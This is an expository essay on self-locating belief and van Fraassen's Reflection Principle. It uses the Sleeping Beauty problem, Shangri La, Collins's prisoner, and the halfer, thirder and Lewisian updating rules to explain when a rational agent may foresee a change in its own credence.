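# The Reflection Principle and Self-Locating Belief: When May a Rational Agent Foresee Its Own Change of Mind?

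## Beliefs about the world and beliefs about one's place in it

A self-locating belief is a belief about who, where or when one is. "Today is Monday" and "I am in the library" are self-locating. "Lead has atomic number 82" is not, because it has the same truth-value whoever thinks it and whenever they do. Philosophers and decision theorists became interested in the distinction when they found that the standard mathematical account of changing one's mind works well for beliefs about the world, but that there is no agreed way to extend it to self-locating beliefs. This creates a problem for the Reflection Principle, a rule proposed by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen in 1984, which says that what one believes now should agree with what one expects to believe later. In a thought experiment about a sleeper and a coin, a perfectly rational person seems to break the rule knowingly.

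### Credence and conditionalization

The standard Bayesian account replaces all-or-nothing belief with credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that obeys the rules of probability. A person spreads her credence over worlds (often called "uncentred worlds" in the literature). A world is a complete way things could be, but it doesn't specify who she is or when she is in it. Her credence in a claim is her total credence in the worlds where it is true. Meacham (2010), in *Unravelling the Tangled Web*, compares worlds to maps that cover all of space and time. We have many candidate maps, trust some more than others, and use evidence to adjust that trust.

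Conditionalization is the rule for adjusting it. One's new credence in A, after learning exactly E, should be one's old credence in A given E:

new credence in A = old credence in (A and E) ÷ old credence in E

Suppose a woman is waiting for a friend's train and wonders whether a storm has hit the coast. She divides her credence like this:

| | Train late | Train on time |
|---|---|---|
| Storm | 0.3 | 0.1 |
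| No storm | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Her credence in a storm is 0.3 + 0.1, or 0.4. Then the train comes in late. She strikes out the right-hand column and divides the remaining entries by their total, 0.4, so that they add up to 1. Her credence in a storm rises to 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or 0.75. A punctual train would have lowered it to 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.17. So she knew beforehand that she would change her mind, but the possible rise and fall balanced. If she weights each possible new credence by how likely she thought it was, she gets 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.17, which comes to 0.4, the credence she started with.

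The rule has the side effect of making certainties permanent, which does no harm in this example. If every world she gives any credence to is a storm world, then striking out some of them leaves only storm worlds, and her credence in a storm stays at 1 whatever she learns. A credence of 0 is also permanent, since rescaling zero gives zero. This is tolerable for a question like the atomic number of lead, because the answer doesn't change while the evidence comes in.

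### The arrow on the map

In 1977 the philosopher John Perry described an amnesiac, Rudolf Lingens, who is lost in the Stanford library. Lingens reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. However much he reads, he won't know who or where he is until he is ready to think that *he* is Rudolf Lingens and that *this* is aisle five on floor six. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) describes him as someone who may have the whole map of the world but lacks the "you are here" arrow.

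In 1979 David Lewis, the philosopher who did most to build a formal theory of self-locating beliefs, described two gods who live in the same world and know every fact about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. A good enough map might let a lost man work out where he is, say by matching the stains on the carpet, but the gods have no more facts about the world to learn. If their situation is possible, someone can know everything about the world and still not know his place in it.

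This kind of ignorance affects what people do, as another of Perry's examples shows. A department meeting starts at noon on 15 September 1976. A professor may believe this the day before, and still believe it throughout the meeting, while she sits in her office because she has lost track of time. She would run down the hall if she came to believe that the meeting starts *now*. Acquiring that belief would not change her map of the world.

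Lewis represented such beliefs with centred worlds instead of worlds. A centred world is a world together with a person and a time in it, so it picks out one position that someone might occupy. Once Lingens has read everything, he puts all his credence on a single world and divides it among the people and places in that world. Any belief about the world can be represented in the new scheme by replacing each world with all the positions it contains. But "today is Monday" can't be represented as a set of worlds, because it is true at some positions in a world and false at others. Evidence about one's own position is called self-locating evidence, and it can rule out many positions without ruling out any world.

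Some philosophers doubt that self-locating beliefs are special. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have argued that Perry's cases are ordinary confusions of identity, like failing to realise that Clark Kent is Superman, and that we can explain action without a separate category of self-locating belief. Their dispute with Perry doesn't affect what follows because, as Meacham points out, the problem of how to update arises under any theory of belief fine-grained enough to express "the world is exactly like this, and I am this person at this time".

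### Why conditionalization fails on "it is noon"

Lewis expected decision theory to change very little if credences were assigned to centred worlds, or positions within worlds, instead of to worlds. He was right about credences at a single moment and about some changes of mind. For example, when Lingens finds a sign that reads "aisle five", he can conditionalize on it like any other evidence.

Conditionalization can fail when a claim's truth changes over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy returns to the professor with the noon meeting for an example. At half past eleven she is correctly certain that it is not noon, so her credence in "it is noon" is 0. Half an hour later she ought to be certain that it is noon, but conditionalization can never raise a credence of 0. Looking at the clock doesn't help, because to update on "it is noon" she would have to divide by her old credence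 in it, which is 0. She has made no mistake and the clock is working. The rule fails because the claim changed from false to true while her opinion of it stayed fixed.

Richard Jeffrey's more flexible version of the rule, which allows for uncertain evidence, fails on these beliefs just as badly. By 2022 there was a general consensus, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the old rules need amending or supplementing, but no consensus on how. Some proposals translate credences across time, so that Wednesday's credence that it is raining *today* becomes Thursday's credence that it rained *yesterday*. Others update the credences in worlds first and then work out the person's position.

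As long as the professor has a reliable watch, the choice seems to be only about how to keep track of her beliefs. She knows how much time has passed, so she can shift all her self-locating beliefs forward by half an hour and conditionalize on whatever else she has learned. Shifting them is much harder for someone who can't tell whether she has just woken from one night's sleep or has lived through another day and forgotten it.

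### The Sleeping Beauty experiment

Adam Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, put someone in exactly that position. The days given here are the ones later writers usually use. On Sunday, researchers tell Beauty, who is ideally rational, everything that is going to happen, and then put her to sleep. If a fair coin lands Heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands Tails, they wake her twice, on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each brief waking, they put her back to sleep with a drug that makes her forget it. When she wakes, she can't tell from her experience which day it is. When she first wakes, what should her credence be that the coin landed Heads?

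She knows that she is in one of three situations, for which Elga's labels have stuck:

| Awakening | Coin | Day | What the researchers do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | Heads | Monday | Erase her memory of the waking and let her sleep through Tuesday |
| T1 | Tails | Monday | Erase her memory of the waking and wake her again on Tuesday |
| T2 | Tails | Tuesday | Erase her memory of the waking and end the wakings |

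For the purposes of the puzzle, there are two worlds, one for each way the coin can land, and three centred worlds. T1 and T2 belong to the same world and differ only in which day it is. The table omits the fourth combination, Heads and Tuesday, because Beauty is asleep then and can't consider which day it is.

The drug resets Beauty's beliefs to what they were just before she fell asleep, and the researchers give it only after a waking. So when she wakes on Monday she has not yet forgotten anything, though she can't tell that she hasn't. Elga remarks that the drug need not even exist, as long as she believes the researchers' description. The researchers can toss the coin before they first wake her or after the Monday waking, since they wake her on Monday however it lands, and Elga holds that the timing makes no difference to what her credence should be.

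The Sleeping Beauty problem predates Elga, who credits its name to Robert Stalnaker. Stalnaker first met examples of this kind in unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff (1990), in *One Self*, eventually published a related case with a different purpose. Every room of a vast hotel holds a drugged sleeper, and the organisers of a game either wake everyone or wake only those sleepers for whom 75 coin tosses match a pattern fixed in advance. A sleeper who wakes has to judge which game the organisers played, and Zuboff says he should bet heavily that they woke everyone. Unlike Elga's puzzle, this case involves many people, each of whom wakes at most once, and no one's memory is erased. In both cases, the sleeper tries to infer something about the world from being awake.

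The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein came closer in 1997 with an abstract decision tree that involves no sleeper. A chance move sends the decision maker left or right. On the left he reaches one decision point. On the right he reaches two in succession, provided he continues at the first. He can't tell any of the three points apart. Piccione and Rubinstein described two ways he could form beliefs about where he is. He could assign each point its share of all visits over many repetitions, which is 1/3. Or he could keep the original 1/2 for left and split the other 1/2 evenly between the two points on the right, giving each 1/4. They found both methods reasonable and took no firm view.

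Philosophers have been less reticent. They now divide mainly into three camps, and what separates the camps is as much the credence Beauty should have after somebody tells her that it is Monday as the one she should have on waking:

| Position | Credence in Heads on waking | Credence in Heads after learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewisian halfer | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 |

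The second position is named after Lewis, who defended it in a 2001 reply to Elga. Its figure of 2/3 comes from conditionalization. If Beauty gives 1/2 to H1 and 1/4 each to T1 and T2, then learning that it is Monday eliminates T2, and her credence in H1 becomes 1/2 divided by the remaining 3/4, which is 2/3. Double halfers do not conditionalize on "it is Monday" in this way. Ackermans (2026) reports in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* that most published positions are thirder, including Elga's. Ackermans also argues for the thirder answer, and a majority does not settle the question. All three positions have had defenders in print for years, and a new defence of the Lewisian one appeared as recently as 2025.

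The thirders' answer conflicts with the Reflection Principle. On Sunday, Beauty's credence in Heads is 1/2, which nobody disputes. But if the thirders are right, she is also certain on Sunday that her credence will be 1/3 when she wakes on Monday. Elga drew attention to this conflict and credits his colleague Ned Hall with pointing it out to him. The usual reasons for foreseeing a change of mind don't seem to apply. Beauty expects no lapse of reasoning, and the drug comes too late to affect her first waking. She also expects no news about the world, since she has known all along that the researchers would wake her on Monday, and she may even have known exactly what the room would look like.

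The Lewisian halfer has a version of the same problem. If the researchers have promised to tell Beauty on Monday what day it is, she can foresee on Sunday that her credence in heads will rise to 2/3. The double halfer's credence stays at 1/2 throughout this experiment.

Elga says that Beauty goes from treating the time as irrelevant to how the coin landed to treating it as relevant. On Monday she thinks it might be Tuesday, and if it is Tuesday the coin can't have landed Heads. This describes how her credence changes, but it doesn't yet explain why she should wait until Monday to change it. The woman on the platform had a good reason to keep her credence at 0.4, since the train might have raised or lowered it. Beauty doesn't have that reason, because she knows on Sunday which way her credence will move and to what figure.

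## The Reflection Principle and the conditions it rests on

In 1984 van Fraassen stated the Reflection Principle as a condition on the credence someone has now in a claim A, on the supposition that she will have a certain credence r in it later:

P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r

Someone who satisfies the principle treats her later self as an expert. If she is sure that by tomorrow evening she will have credence 0.7 in rain at the weekend, she should already have credence 0.7 in it. If she is unsure what she will think tomorrow, her present credence should be the average of the credences she might have then, weighted by how likely she thinks she is to have each one. Her present credence then equals her expected later credence. This is called the martingale property, because a martingale in probability theory is a quantity whose expected next value is its current value.

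Van Fraassen (1995) later proposed a general version of the principle, also meant to cover people whose opinions are too vague for exact numbers. *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* (Halpern 2018) states it for exact credences: a person's present credence in A must lie between the lowest and highest credences in A that she might have at a given later time.

The 1984 principle implies the martingale property, which in turn implies the general version, but neither implication holds in reverse. Suppose a football supporter has credence 0.5 that his team will win on Saturday, and thinks his credence on Friday is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. He knows that he overreacts to team news, so his current credence in a win is only 0.7 conditional on a Friday credence of 0.9, and 0.3 conditional on a Friday credence of 0.1. The martingale property holds for this claim, because his expected credence for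 Friday is 0.5, the same as today's. But he violates the 1984 principle, which requires the conditional credences to be 0.9 and 0.1. (The martingale property does imply the 1984 principle if it holds for every claim, including claims about his own Friday credences, and he will know on Friday what those credences are.) Now suppose that his present credence is 0.2 and that he has the same expectations about Friday. He then violates the martingale property as well, since his expected credence for Friday is still 0.5, but he satisfies the general version because 0.2 lies between 0.1 and 0.9.

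The thirder's Beauty can't satisfy even that. Her credence in Heads is 1/2 on Sunday, but the only credence she might have when she wakes on Monday is 1/3, so the permitted range contains only 1/3. She also violates the Sure-Thing Principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1954 and which Halpern treats as essentially a special case of the general version. Under this principle, if an agent's credence in A will be the same whatever she learns, she should already have that credence.

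### Why someone who conditionalizes obeys it

The best reason to accept the 1984 principle is that it follows from conditionalization, given some assumptions about the evidence. The woman waiting for the train can show how. Suppose that the train may also be cancelled, and that she divides her credence like this:

| | Cancelled | Late | On time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.1 |
| No storm | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.5 |

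Her credence in a storm is 0.4, as before. If the train is cancelled, it will rise to 0.09 ÷ 0.12, or 0.75. If the train is late, it will rise to 0.21 ÷ 0.28, also 0.75. If the train is on time, it will fall to 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or 1/6. So her later credence will be 0.75 exactly when the train is late or cancelled. Her present credence in a storm, given that her later credence will be 0.75, is therefore (0.09 + 0.21) ÷ (0.12 + 0.28), which is 0.75, as the principle requires.

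The same reasoning works for any list of possible pieces of evidence E₁, E₂, ... Eₙ that form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true. If she learns Eᵢ, her later credence in A will be her present credence in A given Eᵢ. Supposing that her later credence will be r therefore amounts to supposing that she will learn one of the pieces of evidence given which her credence in A is already r. When she pools several columns that each contain the same proportion of A, the proportion can't change, so the answer is r again. The martingale property then follows by averaging over all the columns:

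P_now(A) = P_now(E₁) × P_now(A | E₁) + ... + P_now(Eₙ) × P_now(A | Eₙ)

An average can't lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it, so the general version follows too.

This derivation assumes that she will learn exactly one item on the list, that the item will be true, and that she will conditionalize on it. She must also be certain of all this now and know her own present conditional credences. Van Fraassen argued in 1995 that conditionalizing entails Reflection. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, reports a flaw that Jonathan Weisberg found in this argument. The argument doesn't distinguish the opinions a person might in fact arrive at from those she thinks she might arrive at. Someone who will always conditionalize perfectly, but suspects that she won't, has no reason to defer to her later self.

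### Forgetting, drugs and the road to Shangri La

Most of the early objections involved suspicions of this kind. Van Fraassen compared them to the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would lose his judgement when he heard the Sirens. In David Christensen's 1991 version, a drug called LSQ gives people credence 0.99 that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who learns that he is about to take LSQ knows he will soon have this credence, so the 1984 principle requires him to have it now. That is plainly wrong, because taking the drug is no evidence that he can fly.

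Ordinary forgetting is enough to produce a counterexample to Reflection. In William Talbott's example, also from 1991, a man is eating spaghetti for dinner. He knows that he will eventually forget what he ate this evening but will remember that he eats spaghetti for dinner about one day in ten, so his later credence that he had spaghetti tonight will be 0.1. If he followed Reflection, he would lower his credence to 0.1 now, which would be foolish while he is looking at the plate. His credence will later fall because he will have lost evidence he has now, without gaining any that suggests he ate something else.

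In both examples, something goes wrong in the person's mind. In 2003 Frank Arntzenius published a case in which this need not happen. A traveller is going to Shangri La, and its guardians toss a fair coin to choose his route. If it lands heads, he goes by the mountains and keeps his memories of them. If it lands tails, he goes by the sea, and when he arrives the guardians replace his memories of the sea with memories of the mountains. The traveller knows all this. Suppose the coin lands heads. On the mountain path, his credence that he is travelling by the mountains is 1, because he can see where he is. When he arrives, his credence that he came by the mountains will be 1/2, because he would have the same vivid memories of them if he had come by sea.

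Nobody tampers with this traveller, he reasons well throughout, and all his memories are accurate. He loses his certainty only because of what the guardians would have done to him if the coin had landed the other way. It would be absurd for him to doubt his route while he is walking it, so his credence in the mountain route stays at 1 even though he knows it will later be 1/2. This violates the 1984 principle. It also violates the general version, because 1/2 is the only value in the range of his expected future credences. Before the toss there was no conflict, since his credence was 1/2 and he expected it to be 1/2 on arrival. The conflict begins when he learns something on the road that his later evidence will not preserve.

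Beauty is in a similar position on her first waking, because her memory is intact but she cannot tell that it is. The traveller's earlier credence is better informed than his later one, which makes it easy to say why he should keep it while he can. But Beauty loses no knowledge about the coin between Sunday and Monday.

### Briggs's qualified and distorted versions

One response to such cases is to limit the principle to people who expect their opinions to improve. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, describes van Fraassen's original as a principle about learning, or about favourable epistemic changes in general. Briggs made the limit exact. Under Qualified Reflection, a person must satisfy the 1984 principle for a claim A provided that she is now certain of two things about every piece of evidence B that she might receive:

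- her later credence in A given B will be the same as her present credence in A given B;
- if she becomes certain of B, then B is true.

Briggs proves this version from the probability axioms, under the idealizing assumptions that the person knows her own present credences, that her possible evidence forms a partition, and that she may be certain conditionalization is the right way to update. The proof is essentially the train calculation. The man who expects to take LSQ fails the condition about later credences if the drug distorts his reasoning, and the other condition if it feeds him false evidence. The diner and the traveller fail the condition about later credences, because neither will end up with the credence his present self would endorse given the evidence.

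Hardly anyone is entirely certain of either condition, so Qualified Reflection by itself would apply to almost nobody. Briggs therefore adds a correction for people who think they may go wrong:

P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r − D_r

Here D_r is the amount by which she expects r to exceed the credence her evidence would justify, averaged over the ways she might come to have credence r. If she expects r to be too low, D_r is negative. Briggs calls the rule Distorted Reflection.

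Patrick Maher's example of a persuasive magician shows how the correction works. You are 90 percent certain that your friend Persi knows how a fair coin landed. If he doesn't know, he will guess, and he is so eloquent that he will convince you completely whether he knows or not. Given that he reports heads, there is a 0.9 chance that he knows and a 0.05 chance that he guessed correctly, so the chance of heads is 0.95. Your future credence will be 1, so D_r is 0.05, and your present credence in heads, supposing Persi will convince you of it, should be 0.95.

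With LSQ the correction can be much larger. If no evidence could justify credence 0.99 in flying, D_r cancels the drug's effect entirely. Briggs also considers a version in which some evidence could, such as God descending from the clouds to announce that the man can fly. Suppose the announcement has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, that without it his credence in flying should be 0.001, and that the drug makes him believe it has happened. If he thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that someone will give him LSQ, his current credence in flying, conditional on his future credence being 0.99, should be about 0.011. If the chance of LSQ is only 1 in 1,000, it should be about 0.5, because the announcement and the drug are then equally likely explanations of his future confidence.

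Distorted Reflection must hold for anyone whose present credences are coherent. As Briggs acknowledges, if one writes out the definition of D_r and simplifies, the equation reduces to a quantity equalling itself. It is useful in the way that Bayes's theorem is, because it breaks a number that is hard to estimate into parts that are easier. Qualified Reflection addresses whether people should defer to their later selves, and Briggs accepts a consequence of it that some will dislike. In an example adapted from Luc Bovens, a scientist at a small university believes that he has made a great discovery, but he knows that most people in his position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs argues that if he really expects true evidence, and expects it not to mislead him, he should lower his credence now rather than wait for the evidence to arrive. This seems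 right, since he already knows the record of other scientists who made similar claims.

Briggs's larger aim was to protect conditionalization. Van Fraassen's first argument for Reflection used a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens, and the standard argument for conditionalization has the same form. Rescorla (2016), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, notes that some philosophers find Reflection so implausible that they conclude betting arguments of this kind must be flawed. Christensen argued that these arguments fail because credences held at different times don't have to fit together, any more than two people's credences do. Briggs thinks this goes too far, because a person who couldn't rely on some fit between her earlier and later opinions couldn't plan or draw inferences over time.

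Briggs distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt. Someone who believes both A and not-A is incoherent, since his beliefs can't all be true. Someone who believes *that he believes* both A and not-A doubts himself. He must be wrong about either his own beliefs or A, but it is possible to hold contradictory beliefs, and he may have good evidence that he does. Briggs argues that an agent who violates conditionalization is incoherent over time, while one who violates Reflection only suspects that he will be. Someone with reason to fear that his memory will be undetectably erased ought to suspect this, so it is reasonable for him to violate Reflection.

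This accounts well for the drug and spaghetti cases and adequately for Shangri La, but less well for Beauty. If the thirders are right, Qualified Reflection doesn't apply to her, because she knows she won't reach 1/3 by conditionalizing her Sunday credences on anything about the world. But she doesn't doubt her later self, since she thinks 1/3 will be the right credence to have on Monday.

### A memory and a clock

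Halpern approached the problem with a model that he and Mark Tuttle had developed for reasoning about knowledge and probability in computing systems. Such systems often have no shared clock, and their parts have limited memory. In the model, a run is a complete history of the system, so it corresponds to a world. A point is a run together with a time, so it corresponds to a centred world with the person fixed. At each point an agent has a local state, which contains all his information. He can't distinguish two points if his local state is the same at both.

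Halpern defines an agent as having synchrony if any two points he can't distinguish have the same time, so that he always knows what time it is. An agent has perfect recall if, at any two points he can't distinguish, he has been through the same sequence of local states. His present state then encodes every earlier state he has been in. Halpern leaves immediate repetitions out of the sequence, so an agent with perfect recall may not know how long he spent in each state.

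One of Halpern's examples has both properties. Alice tosses a coin that lands heads with probability 2/3, and then a fair one. Bob sees nothing when she tosses the first coin, but he notices that time has passed, which Halpern represents as a new local state, "tick". Without the tick, Bob couldn't tell the moment after the first toss from the moment before it, and synchrony would fail. After the second toss, Bob learns how the first coin landed. His credence that it landed heads moves from 2/3 to either 1 or 0. The expected value of his new credence is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3, which equals his earlier credence.

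The theorem behind this example, Halpern's Theorem 4.1, covers claims about the whole run, such as how a coin lands, but not claims about what time it is. If an agent has synchrony and perfect recall, he updates by conditionalization, so his credence in a claim about the run at the next moment will be his present credence conditional on what he will then know. This is because his local state is different at every moment of a run, and each state determines the ones before it. Any history he considers possible at 11:31 is therefore one he already considered possible at 11:30. At any given time, the possible pieces of evidence divide the worlds among them without overlap, which is the partition that the derivation of Reflection needs.

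So for an agent who calculates correctly from fixed starting credences, synchrony and perfect recall together guarantee the principle. The model excludes the drug LSQ, because an agent's credences at each point come from those starting credences and his information. A violation therefore has to come from a failure of perfect recall or from not knowing the time. Halpern illustrates the former with someone who sees a coin land heads and knows that in a year she will have forgotten the result. She will know the date, but her credence in heads will have fallen from 1 to 1/2. The traveller in Shangri La also lacks perfect recall by Halpern's definition, even though he has forgotten nothing, because two different journeys lead to the same state on arrival. When he arrives by the mountains, he again considers the sea route possible, though he had ruled it out.

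Whether Beauty has perfect recall depends on which of her states the model includes. If it includes her periods of sleep, she lacks perfect recall, because on Tuesday she can't remember having been awake and then asleep again. She has it if the model includes only her states before, during and after the experiment, since the Monday and Tuesday wakings then count as one state repeated. This second model also fits a story without the amnesia drug, in which she is unaware of time passing and the experiment lasts longer if the coin lands Tails. The question about the coin is the same in both stories. Halpern concludes that the problem comes from her not knowing what time it is, and that the forgetting is incidental.

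### Collins's prisoner

An example that Arntzenius credits to John Collins tests this diagnosis because it involves no forgetting. A prisoner has two clocks in his cell. Both run at the right speed, but clock A initially reads 6 p.m. and clock B reads 7 p.m. He knows that one of them shows the true time, and he gives each a credence of 1/2. He also knows that his jailers have tossed a fair coin and will turn off his cell light at midnight if it landed heads, but leave it on if it landed tails.

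There are four worlds, each with credence 1/4: A is right and the coin landed heads, A is right and it landed tails, B is right and it landed heads, B is right and it landed tails. At a true 11:30 the light is on in all of them, but the prisoner's evidence depends on which clock is right:

| Clock that is right | What he sees at a true 11:30 | Worlds he can't rule out | Credence in heads |
|---|---|---|---|
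| A | A reads 11:30, B reads 12:30, light on | A and heads, A and tails, B and tails | 1/3 |
| B | A reads 10:30, B reads 11:30, light on | All four | 1/2 |

If clock A is in fact right, clock B reads 12:30, so he must allow that it may already be past midnight. The light would be off by then if the coin had landed heads, and it is still on, so he can rule out the world in which B is right and the coin landed heads. Three equally likely worlds remain, and the coin landed heads in only one of them, so his credence in heads is 1/3. (Halpern's preprint prints 2/3 in one place, but its list of runs gives 1/3.) If clock B is right, both clocks read earlier than midnight and he learns nothing from the light.

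At the start, the prisoner's credence in heads is 1/2, but he can calculate that his expected credence at a true 11:30 is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/12. This violates the martingale property. He also violates the 1984 principle, because on the supposition that his credence at 11:30 will be 1/3, he should conclude that clock A is right, which leaves the chance of heads at 1/2. He still satisfies the general version, because 1/2 is the upper end of the range from 1/3 to 1/2.

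The derivation of Reflection from conditionalization fails here because the two sets of readings the prisoner might see at 11:30 do not partition the worlds. One set is compatible with three of the four worlds and the other with all four, so their probabilities, taken as evidence about worlds, are 3/4 and 1. They overlap because in some worlds the prisoner will see both sets, an hour apart.

Arntzenius took the case to show that a person can have good reason to distrust his later credences even when he expects to lose neither memory nor reason. He pointed out that at 11:30 the prisoner's credence that clock B is right will be 1/3 if A is right and 1/2 if B is right. So if the prisoner supposes, at seven o'clock, that his credence in B will be 1/3 at 11:30, he should be certain that B is wrong. His credence in B on that supposition is then 0, but the 1984 principle requires it to be 1/3.

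Halpern replies that the prisoner should trust all the later beliefs he is aware of having. But the prisoner can't recognise a belief as the one he has at 11:30, because he never knows when it is 11:30. Halpern notes that Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made essentially the same point. The woman on the platform can illustrate it. Suppose she considers the credence in a storm that she will have ten minutes before a storm arrives. That credence may well be 0.4, even though a storm is certain at any moment that fits the description. This doesn't show that her judgement is poor, since she won't know that the moment fits. "My credence at a true 11:30" has the same defect as a guide for the prisoner, because the description contains information about the clocks that he will lack when he has the credence.

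Halpern supports the reply by changing the story slightly. Clock A now shows the true time, and if the coin landed heads, the light goes out when the jailer's clock reads midnight. The prisoner doesn't know whether the jailer's clock agrees with A or with B. He now has synchrony. At 11:30, there is a 1/4 probability that the light is already off, in which case his credence in heads is 1, and a 3/4 probability that it is still on, in which case his credence in heads is 1/3. His expected credence is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, the same as his initial credence.

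The same calculation works in Collins's original story for the moment when clock A *reads* 11:30, whatever the true time is. The prisoner can recognise that moment, and his expected credence at that moment is 1/2. This makes Halpern's reply convincing in the prisoner's case. The drift to 5/12 comes from choosing a time by a clock he can't identify.

Halpern's defence of the general version is harder to assess. Getting 1/2 as a weighted average of 1/3 and 1/2 requires weights of 0 and 1 respectively, although the prisoner thinks he is equally likely to have either credence at 11:30. Halpern grants that these weights look strange, but attributes this to an intuition carried over from agents who have a clock. For them, the weights are the probabilities of receiving each piece of evidence. The prisoner is certain to see both the 10:30 and 11:30 readings with the light on at some point, so his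 weights can't be probabilities of that kind. That may be so, but someone who satisfies only this version of the principle can still know which way his credence at a given time will move on average. Halpern proves a similar result for any agent who has perfect recall but no clock, provided that the agent assigns credence to his possible positions in a particular way, which Elga's thirder does not.

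The prisoner's way out isn't available to the thirder's Beauty either. Although she won't recognise Monday when it comes, her credence in Heads will be 1/3 at every waking, so the gap between 1/2 and 1/3 can't come from singling out the Monday waking. She will also be fully aware that her credence is 1/3.

Arntzenius concluded from such cases that credences can rationally change in ways other than conditionalization. They can *shift*, as the professor's credence in "it is noon" must when noon comes, and they can *spread*. Suppose someone in Fairfax knows that tomorrow a laboratory in Canberra will create a perfect replica of his brain, in a vat, with the experience of being in Fairfax. Today he is sure where he is. Tomorrow he should divide his credence between the two cities, even though nobody has tampered with his brain. Conditionalization cannot produce this change because it only eliminates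 possibilities, and the replica adds one.

Katja Grace, in *Person moments make sense of anthropics*, accepts that credences should change in these ways but argues that both changes are really conditionalization. She treats a person as a series of momentary agents, each of whom starts from the same prior credences and conditionalizes on what he can infer from his connections to the others. Usually a momentary agent knows that he comes a second after one who knew certain facts, so he can take over those facts and adjust the time, and the series behaves like one person updating in the normal way. The man in Fairfax is different, because tomorrow two momentary agents will remember being him. Each has to conditionalize on being *one of* his successors, which leaves both cities open. The change looks like a violation only if one assumes that the earlier and later agents are the same person and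 should therefore share all their evidence.

Forgetting needs no special treatment on this view either. Arntzenius had suggested elsewhere that a person who will be forced to change his credences irrationally might do best to give up credences altogether. Grace sees no need for that, since a damaged memory is just an unusual connection to an earlier agent, and the later agent can take account of it like any other evidence.

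Grace's account explains how Beauty could be rational on both Sunday and Monday while violating Reflection. It doesn't settle whether she should violate it, because a momentary agent can't reach a credence by conditionalization without prior credences over all the positions he might occupy. Grace says that what the later agents should believe is debated, and that the whole debate can be framed as one about those priors and the possibilities they range over. A momentary Beauty will arrive at 1/3 if her prior gives each waking the full weight of its world, and at 1/2 if it divides each world's weight among its wakings.

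## Three rules for using self-locating evidence

When Beauty wakes, she can't rule out either world, but she could be in either of two positions in the Tails world and only one in the Heads world. Halfers and thirders disagree about whether this difference should affect her credence in Heads, and each camp's answer generalises to a rule for other cases.

### How each rule works

Let P(w) be the credence that someone had in a world w before the experiment, and let N(w) be the number of positions in w that fit everything she now knows. Under the Halfer Rule, she sets her credence to 0 in every world where N(w) is 0. For the remaining worlds:

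new credence in w = P(w) ÷ (sum of P over all worlds where N is at least 1)

A surviving world gets the same weight whether it contains one fitting position or a thousand. Under the thirder rule, the number matters:

new credence in w = P(w) × N(w) ÷ (sum of P × N over all worlds)

Lewis's answers come from a rule that uses the proportion of fitting positions in each world. Let M(w) be the number of positions in w that fitted what she knew when she woke:

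new credence in w = P(w) × N(w)/M(w) ÷ (sum of P × N/M over all worlds)

When she wakes, N and M are the same, so Lewis's rule agrees with the Halfer Rule. They can differ when she learns more about her position.

Beauty starts with a credence of 1/2 in each world. On waking, N is 1 for Heads and 2 for Tails. Once she learns that it is Monday, N is 1 for both, but M is still 1 for Heads and 2 for Tails. Her credence in Heads is therefore:

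| Rule | On Sunday | On waking | After learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfer Rule | 1/2 | 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2 | 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2 |
| Thirder rule | 1/2 | 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/2 × 2) = 1/3 | 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2 |
| Lewis's rule | 1/2 | 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/2 × 2/2) = 1/2 | 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3 |

The double halfer's answers are those of the Halfer Rule.

In most of life, the choice between the rules makes no difference. Halpern proves that the Halfer Rule and the thirder rule agree exactly when every world that the agent hasn't ruled out contains the same number of fitting positions. This is always true of someone with a reliable clock, who has one position in each world, so the woman on the platform never has to choose. In other cases the rules can disagree widely. Suppose a coin has a 0.99 chance of landing heads, and the researchers will wake Beauty once if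 it does and 9,900 times if it doesn't. By the thirder rule, she should go to sleep 99 percent certain of heads and wake up 99 percent certain of tails, though she knew all along that she would wake. By the Halfer Rule, she should still be 99 percent certain of heads when she wakes.

### Elga's argument for 1/3

Elga argues for 1/3 in two steps. In each, he supposes that the researchers tell Beauty something more after she wakes, and asks what she should then believe.

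Suppose they tell her that the coin landed Tails. She now knows that she is in T1 or T2, which feel exactly alike and belong to the same world, so no fact about the world favours one over the other. Elga thinks that even a very restricted principle of indifference requires her to give them equal credence. But her credence in T1 after learning this should equal her earlier credence in T1 given Tails. So she should already have given T1 and T2 equal credence before they told her.

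Now suppose they tell her instead that it is Monday. The timing of the toss makes no difference, so Elga assumes that they will toss the coin that night. Since the coin is fair and nobody has tossed it yet, her credence in Heads should be 1/2. This should again match the credence she already had in Heads given that it is Monday, so H1 and T1 must have been equally likely too. If all three situations are equally likely, each has credence 1/3.

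The argument hardly depends on the principle of indifference. As Halpern points out, if H1 and T1 have equal credence, Beauty's credence in Heads must be below 1/2 unless she is certain on waking that it isn't Tuesday. A halfer who admits that Beauty doesn't know the day must therefore reject one of two other premises. One is that she should give credence 1/2 to Heads when a fair coin has not yet been tossed, even if she knows it is Monday. The other is that her credence after learning something should match her earlier credence conditional on it.

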